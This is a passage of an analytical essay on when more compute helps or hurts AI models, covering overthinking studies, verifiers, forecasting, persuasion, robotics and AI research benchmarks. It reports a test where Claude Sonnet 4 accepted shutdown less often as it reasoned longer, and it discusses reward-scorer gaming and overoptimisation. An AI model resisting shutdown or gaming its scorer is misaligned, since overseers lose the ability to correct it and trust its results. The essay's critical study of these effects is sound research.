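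The rate can also change sharply from one version to the next. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate was 38 points lower for the next version, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI lost some of this gain, unless a change in the test explains the increase.

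These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because companies rarely publish the size of their models or the details of their training. But if scale were the main cause, equally capable models probably wouldn't differ this much.

Simple arithmetic shows how training could produce guessing. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". It then gains by guessing even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

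c / (1 + c).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 90% when it loses nine. A more capable model is right more often, but it has the same incentive to guess when it is unsure. A low rate of guessing doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declines every question never guesses.

### Newer models that do worse

New models can also lose abilities that their predecessors had. AISI reports in a footnote that newer models did worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, and says a fuller analysis will follow. Some of these losses may be due to chance. If two equally good models each try a task five times, with a 50% chance of success each time, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. Chance matters much less on tasks that models almost always pass or almost always fail.

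Other losses have a more definite cause. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench v4.0, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too soon.

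Such losses are not inverse scaling in the strict sense, because the extra compute may not have caused them. A new model also differs from the old one in its data and training methods.

### Longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on four kinds of task: simple counting with irrelevant information, predicting students' grades, logic grid puzzles, and questions about AI safety.

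The simplest prompts state that you have an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant probability puzzles or pieces of code, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Other prompts imitate famous problems. One mentions a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. When the researchers added more distractions, o3 became more accurate, apparently because the paradox was harder to recognise.

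Gema and colleagues describe five ways in which longer reasoning went wrong.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant information distracts the model | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% on counting with probability puzzles, and to about 80% with code |
| A familiar framing triggers a memorised solution | OpenAI's models resisted most distractions but treated trivial questions as famous paradoxes |
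| Misleading correlations replace sensible assumptions | Models gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress when predicting grades |
| The model loses focus during a long deduction | On logic grids, the longest answers tested too many possibilities and doubted sound conclusions |
| Worrying behaviour increases | Claude Sonnet 4 more often objected to being switched off |

DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, on counting questions that included five probability puzzles.

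Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to show the effect, so the tasks don't measure how common it is. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, one of which contains irrelevant information, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Distractions about unrelated subjects, such as philosophy, lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most 2 points.

### Does the length cause the errors?

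A model that gets stuck on a problem may write more and also be more likely to give a wrong answer, so longer reasoning could accompany wrong answers even if the extra reasoning does no harm.

The strength of this objection depends on how the researchers varied length. In their "natural" setup, they gave no length instructions, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every rank covers the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain differences between ranks. But a model may get stuck on one attempt and not on another, and the ranking doesn't correct for that.

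In the "controlled" setup, the researchers chose a reasoning budget, told the model to use all of it, and compared average accuracy across budgets. The budget didn't depend on how any attempt went, so a drop in accuracy at larger budgets is much better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors.

The logic grid results fail this test. In the natural setup, all nine models did worse in their longer answers, but in the controlled setup, four improved with a larger budget and the other five showed no clear trend. DeepSeek R1's drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% also appeared only in the natural setup. Confusion may well explain both declines.

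All three Claude models did worse with larger token budgets on counting puzzles that included probabilities. The order to use every token might have made them invent complications, but that doesn't explain the results, because they also got worse when the prompt told them they didn't need to use the whole budget.

A little algebra suggests why easy questions are most at risk. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. If these probabilities stay the same, accuracy moves towards

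r / (r + h).

With r = 10% and h = 2%, that level is 83%. After ten rounds of revision, a model that started at 40% accuracy would reach 71%, while one that started at 98% would fall to 87%. Revision therefore hurts accuracy on easy questions, even though it helps on hard ones. If a verifier prevents the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, h is zero and accuracy can only rise.

### Stated wishes to keep running

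In Survival Instinct, one of the safety tests, models answer questions about how they feel about being switched off. In a typical question, developers tell the model they will unplug it now that they have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed.

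These are multiple-choice answers about feelings, and they don't show that the model would resist being switched off. In its longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated. The prompt also told it to use its entire budget, which encourages long reflection on a question that needs little thought.

Selection may also explain part of the result. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety tests on nine models, which gives 135 combinations, and highlighted this test because its trend was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. The finding is a good reason to run safety tests at both short and long reasoning lengths, but it is poor evidence that longer reasoning generally increases self-preservation in models.

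### Overthinking studies from 2026

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning length more finely, from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, in two open models from early 2025, R1-32B and s1-32B. The researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and cut the model off when it reached the token budget.

On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. Accuracy clearly plateaued on both tests but declined only slightly.

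Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the model changed its answer. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. These counts can't be reconciled with the test scores. From 1,000 tokens onwards, they list 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which would add 111 correct answers on a test with 60 problems. Accuracy also rose by 2 points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, where the reported changes should have lowered it.

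Their reading of individual cases is more informative. In about two-thirds of 80 harmful changes, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the right answer, 220, then reconsidered whether it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. Adding "Wait" encourages this kind of reconsideration. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline in answers that were long without prompting, but harder problems also lead to longer answers, so the length may not have caused the decline.

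They also found that the best budget depends on a problem's difficulty. On a set of graded mathematics problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest, as the algebra above implies.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy rises with reasoning length at first, then becomes unstable as the model starts to repeat itself.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied Gema and colleagues' natural setup to existing benchmarks. Longer answers were more accurate on Musique, which requires a model to combine several facts, and on TauBench-Retail, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer answers became less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This extends the finding about distractions to more realistic tasks, but the natural setup can't rule out that confusion,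 rather than the extra length, lowered accuracy.

The best models of 2026 show little sign of a general decline with more compute. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at every effort setting from low to maximum, and each step up used more tokens and raised its score on the firm's general index. The index is an average, so it could hide losses on single tests. The model's AA-Omniscience score fell from 44 at high effort to 43 at the next setting, but that difference is too small to mean much.

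### How common the effect is in real work

On long practical tasks, extra inference compute usually helps, but with diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and the agents' solutions kept improving over the whole range. Beyond some point, however, starting a separate attempt helped more than continuing the current one. In AISI's short hacking challenges, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens.

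Some of these tests would not detect a decline. A hacking challenge ends when the agent finds the hidden text that proves success, so the agent can't spoil its answer afterwards. Much real work is similar. A programmer, for example, can keep the last version that passed its tests. But where nothing shows that the agent has succeeded, it may keep working and replace its best answer with a worse one.

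Developers can sometimes prevent these declines. Worked examples ended the decline on grade prediction for every model except o3-mini, because the models could compare each student with similar students whose grades were given. Removing irrelevant material from the prompt should reduce distraction. A developer who has test questions with known answers can find the reasoning length at which accuracy peaks and limit the model to that length.

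Running several shorter attempts also avoids the problem, if there is a way to choose between them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning helps most when a reliable method evaluates the results, and that otherwise it may only multiply mistakes. More compute is therefore most likely to make answers worse in work such as medical advice, where the input contains a lot of irrelevant detail and nobody can quickly tell whether the model's latest answer is better than its first.

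## Tasks limited by information and not computation

Compute can help an AI make better use of the information it already has, but it can't supply a measurement nobody has taken. On some tasks, the missing information is feedback on whether an answer is right. On others, it is precise knowledge of a system in which small errors grow, or experience of the physical world.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

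Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let language models attempt the same problem up to 10,000 times. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising across that range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. METR cites a similar pattern for AlphaCode, DeepMind's early system for programming contests, whose success rate rose from almost nothing to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

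Programs come with tests, which pick out the successful attempt. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes on MATH, a set of competition-style problems: majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and a reward model, a second network that scores each attempt. As the number of attempts by a small Llama model rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, less than half a percentage point per tenfold increase in attempts. These methods levelled off at roughly 100 attempts, though the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred.

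Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives many different wrong answers the rest of the time.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Right answers expected | Copies of the tempting wrong answer expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 | 30 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 20 | 300 |

If a model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include the correct answer, but a majority vote will almost certainly reject it. Extra attempts only make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer. Over a whole test, the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct.

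An imperfect judge does better, but it has a limit of its own. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, s the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. With p = 2%, s = 95% and f = 5%, only 28% of the accepted answers are right, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million. Raising that to 90% requires a judge that accepts only about one in 460 wrong answers.

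Compute can improve the judge up to a point. If an answer must pass three independent checks of the same quality, more than 99% of the accepted answers are right. But checks by the same model are rarely independent, because a mistake that looks plausible once will probably look plausible again.

Brown and colleagues found some reason to think that better judges are possible. They read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on simpler word problems, and over 90% were sound, so a good judge might have been able to use the reasoning to recognize correct answers. Coverage can also overstate a weak model's ability. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, so some of that gain is probably luck, and a lucky guess is useless without an answer key to identify it.

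More attempts can't make up for missing knowledge either. Every Pythia model scored zero on a set of programming-contest problems even after 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they were trained on too little code.

### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning depends on feedback even more than repeated attempts do, because every attempt in training needs a score. A computer can run a unit test in seconds. If an expert needed an hour to judge each attempt, a training run with a million attempts would take about 500 years of full-time work. The scores also have to be accurate, since training strengthens a trick that fools the scorer just as it strengthens a real solution.

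Recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools, showed no such acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration. Labs have also targeted programming and mathematics, so ease of checking may not be the whole explanation.

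Even good tests contain errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. In the programming-contest set, 35 of 122 problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. A test that accepts bad work does more harm than one that wastes compute by rejecting good work, because a system that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find a bad solution that passes.

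### Judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. But it also quotes more favourable ratings from METR, in which newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

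The two accounts are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. But "none useful" suggests that models can't do the work, while METR's ratings describe an ability that improved noticeably within a year. The ratings are better evidence about the trend because they compare models over time, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

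Forecasters can't estimate a doubling time from a handful of verbal ratings. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The shortage of feedback therefore affects forecasters as well as models. The evidence would arrive late whether progress on judgement were slow or fast.

### Substitutes for a verifier

The most reliable substitute is to turn a task into one that a computer can check. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems translated into Lean, and together with a geometry program it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The translation still has to state the right theorem. Most judgement work, such as predicting whether an evaluation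 will be useful, has no formal statement to prove.

Learned judges apply much more widely, but they become less reliable as a system tries harder to please them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by letting one large reward model stand in for the truth and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the imitations scored highly, and checked those answers against the original. For the best of n attempts, the true score followed

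R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the judge. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. Since d grows very slowly with n, reaching the decline takes many attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 10,000 raises d only from about 1.2 to 2.9. The true score peaked higher with larger judges trained on more examples, so compute helps, but it helps most when there are more true labels to learn from.

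People can also break a judgement into parts that are easier to mark, as HealthBench does with criteria written by doctors. This makes scoring cheaper and more consistent, but work gets no credit for good qualities that the criteria leave out.

### Chaos and the range of forecasts

Some questions have a clear answer that anyone will be able to check later, and prediction is still hard because the system magnifies tiny differences. Weather is the standard example. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every T₂ days, a measurement error e grows to a size Δ, at which the forecast is useless, after

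T = T₂ × log₂(Δ/e)

days. Halving the measurement error adds only one doubling time to the forecast, however precise the measurements already are.

Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that cutting errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. That corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half. Even if a finer grid could deliver that precision, making a weather model's grid ten times finer in all three dimensions also requires time steps a tenth as long, which takes about 10,000 times the compute.

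The limit is probably tighter than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each halving of the smallest feature that forecasters can observe therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving adds about 63% as much time as the previous one, so even infinitely many would add in total only 2.7 times as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues put the overall limit at about two weeks.

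Thompson and colleagues found that chess ratings rise in equal steps for each tenfold increase in compute. They found the same kind of relationship in weather prediction, where forecasts improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Part of that improvement must have come from satellites and other instruments introduced over the same decades, so compute alone would probably have improved forecasts less.

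AI has made it possible to forecast weather with far less computation, but it hasn't removed the limit. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) presented GraphCast, a DeepMind model trained on 39 years of past weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Such models still start from the same observations as conventional forecasts.

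Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what later happened, and the adjusted forecasts showed skill beyond 30 days. A real forecaster doesn't have the later weather to adjust to. When they put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment must therefore have corrected GraphCast's own flaws. AI weather models may also understate chaos, since Selz and Craig (2023) found that one failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

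The most direct way to get the missing information is to add sensors, and this improves predictions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts estimated that losing all reports from aircraft would make some short-range forecasts of wind and temperature up to 15% worse. Often, though, reacting to events is easier than predicting them. A ship's captain who gets a new forecast every six hours can adjust course along the way, and so has little use for a perfect forecast a month ahead.

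### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and markets are harder to model than the atmosphere, and nobody knows how accurately they can be predicted. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). A forecaster who is always 91% confident and right 91% of the time scores about 0.08, and one at 89% scores about 0.10. The institute extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters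 around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Matching the best human forecasters wouldn't mean that more compute would keep improving a model's forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even someone who knows that probability exactly expects a Brier score of 0.21 on it. The average score therefore has a floor above zero, as test loss does. No one can measure that floor directly, so a plateau in forecasting scores could be due either to the models' limitations or to the unpredictability of the events.

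Better information noticeably improves forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system that searches for recent news before making a prediction. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without the system and 0.149 for a crowd of human forecasters. The system also used extra training and averaged several predictions, so the news accounts for only part of the gain. Search is also limited to what someone has already published.

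### Persuasion

A writer who wants to change a stranger's mind has to predict how that person will react, usually with very little information about them. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. The randomised experiment had 25,982 participants and used 720 messages on ten US political issues, written by 24 models.

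Persuasiveness showed sharply diminishing returns to model size. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. After the researchers adjusted for this, the link between size and persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant. Modern models nearly always write coherently, so making them larger can add little more persuasiveness in this way.

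That result covers single messages, and a conversation gives a model more information to use. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments on conversations, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Ten times the effective compute was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale of agreement. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

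The most effective prompt was an instruction to use many facts and pieces of evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate, as one would expect if the training rewarded changes of opinion without any fact-checking.

The training worked partly by supplying feedback. The researchers used records of earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among several candidate replies at each turn. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The flat curve for model size is therefore poor evidence that AI persuasion has reached its limit, though it does suggest that data on real reactions could improve persuasion more than a larger model alone. However, both studies measured opinions in paid surveys, where participants agree to read or talk. Getting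 a stranger's attention or vote may be much harder.

### Robot data

Language models started with a huge advantage because people had already written an enormous amount of text. No comparable record exists of the forces and movements needed to fold a shirt or tighten a bolt. A robot that works around the clock produces 8,760 hours of experience a year, and a faster chip doesn't speed up the physical events the robot learns from.

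Where data exist, robot learning seems to follow regular scaling laws. The company Generalist AI (2025) trained its model GEN-0 on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The model's errors in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of data, though better predictions don't translate directly into finished jobs. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving, so compute matters once enough data exist. The company was collecting 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate ten times the data would take nearly five more years, although collection could speed up.

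When robots learn from demonstrations, the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected over 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With data that four people gathered in one afternoon, robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. A narrow physical skill can therefore be taught with little data collection, but general competence requires far more because people have to gather demonstrations in so many kinds of places.

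Video of people is one way to get that variety. *EgoScale* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA, used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with records of hand movements. Prediction error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours. Pretraining on the video raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54%. The robot still needed some data from its own body, since a camera doesn't record how hard someone grips.

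Simulation goes furthest towards replacing real-world experience with compute. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single GPU. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in 20, and what they learned also worked on a real robot.

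Hands are harder to simulate than legs because small errors in friction and contact change what happens to an object. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a hand on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, varying the physics at random so that the hand would cope with the real world. The hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20%. Methods have improved a great deal since, but a robot practising in simulation can still learn only the physics that somebody has put into the simulator or that a model has learned from real recordings.

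### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory science adds a delay that simulation often can't remove. Even fast-growing bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide, and a study of whether a drug prevents relapse within two years takes at least two years. If waiting takes up a share w of a project and AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

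If three-quarters of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only a third faster. Larger gains must come from running fewer experiments or running more at once. Experiments in AI development are a partial exception because they run on computers and their main cost is compute.

Automated laboratories can run many experiments at once. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. Protein production suits this approach because the reactions are small and quick and an instrument can measure the yield, advantages that a drug trial in people lacks.

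Data from past experiments can sometimes replace new experiments. AlphaFold 2 takes minutes or hours to predict a protein structure that used to take months of laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over half a century. Few other fields have an archive as large, accurate and uniform.

When experiments run faster, progress also depends more on interpreting the results correctly. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases the automatic analysis had probably mistaken a known compound for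 a new one. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly, but human chemists took months to establish what the robots had made.

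## AI research as a task

Unlike drug trials, experiments in AI research can run faster with more compute. An AI system that finds a better training method also raises effective compute, which improves every ability that responds to compute.

Early evidence on the returns came from RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks on which both AI agents and human experts worked with a range of budgets. Agents did better on short budgets, but they levelled off after quick gains, while the experts kept finding improvements and overtook them on long ones. METR notes that experts also overtook agents as budgets grew on PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether agents can reproduce published research. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, but the point at which experts overtake agents is still useful to measure, because it shows how much a lab can spend on an agent before a person would have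 achieved more with the same budget.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of running experiments, which makes up a large share of what labs spend on research.

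METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed test loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026.

1. Estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record. After correcting its estimates, which were too low for those six, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

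2. Give an agent the same code and a growing budget. Six models started from record 78, a time of about 86 seconds, and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time.

3. Rerun the agent's solutions. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times.

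4. Find where the curves cross. The horizon is the amount of spending at which the agent's confirmed speed-up equals what a person would have achieved at $2,500 per 1%.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. Opus 4.8 finished about 1.5% ahead of the starting point and GPT-5.5 about 1% ahead. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would have gained 4%.

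Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents wasted much of this money, since they had constant access to 32 GPUs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 in total on GPU time to set 25 records between them. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

Cheaper experiments would barely change the result, though. When METR recalculated the horizons assuming that human progress costs four times as much, Opus 4.8's rose to $14,400. Making the agent four times cheaper would move the crossing to the same point on its curve, but the agent would reach it after spending a quarter as much, or $3,600. This is only slightly above the original $3,300 because the agent runs out of good ideas before it uses up its budget.

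The same recalculation shows how uncertain the dollar figures are. If a person could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120. The quality of the improvements is also a problem. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but those ideas accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

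### The apple-picking model

The expenditure horizon partly grew out of a simple model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent is quick and cheap but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H),

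where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose 30% of the apples are within the agent's reach, and people pick 10% of the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent. The agent works five times as fast as people, but only on the apples it can reach.

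| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 19% |
| $3,000 | 24% | 27% |
| $5,000 | 28% | 41% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 65% |

The expenditure horizon here is a little over $2,000. The first $2,000 spent on the agent achieves 20% of the possible gain, and the next $2,000 adds only 7%. A lab should switch to people earlier, after about $1,000, because each further dollar then achieves more when spent on them.

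In most models of AI-assisted research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a one-time jump by picking the apples that earlier agents couldn't reach, and then progress returns to the human rate. If labs release new agents often enough, the jumps will look like a smooth acceleration.

The model fits much of the evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected up to early 2026. In the speedrun, people invented a new optimiser that cut training time by 21%, while two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1% each. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his small training project over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%, though he did not consider them groundbreaking.

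Agents could still start a runaway process in this model, but only if each doubling of their ability produced more than one further doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. The model leaves out people who work with AI help, and it treats progress as purely a matter of thinking, with no limit on experiments.

### Choosing experiments

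More recent models look considerably stronger on a different test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste, meaning how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison much.

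The benchmark has eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on one GPU or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best attempt as the baseline. They compared the GPU time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 GPU hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

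Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

The models' final scores did not accelerate. Relative to the experts, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Weak returns to experiments can explain why final scores grew more slowly than efficiency. Efficiency that doubles every 3 months grows 16-fold in a year. If the score grows as the 0.2 power of compute, that increases the final score only 1.7-fold, close to the measured 1.8. Models now reach a good result much faster, but their results with the full budget have improved much less.

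Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 reasoned between experiments, and its efficiency rose with the number of tokens. In the most extreme setting, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It began to predict results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Efficiency was 38% higher than in the ordinary maximum setting, and total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval for the efficiency change runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this last step may not have helped, although the trend across all four settings was upward.

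The tasks are easier than real research in one important way, because the model can score its work quickly and accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real gains from noise, the same weakness that produced false progress on NanoGPT. Models are given the problem, so the test doesn't measure whether they can choose one worth solving, a skill closer to what METR's judgement tasks require.

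### Why both results can be right

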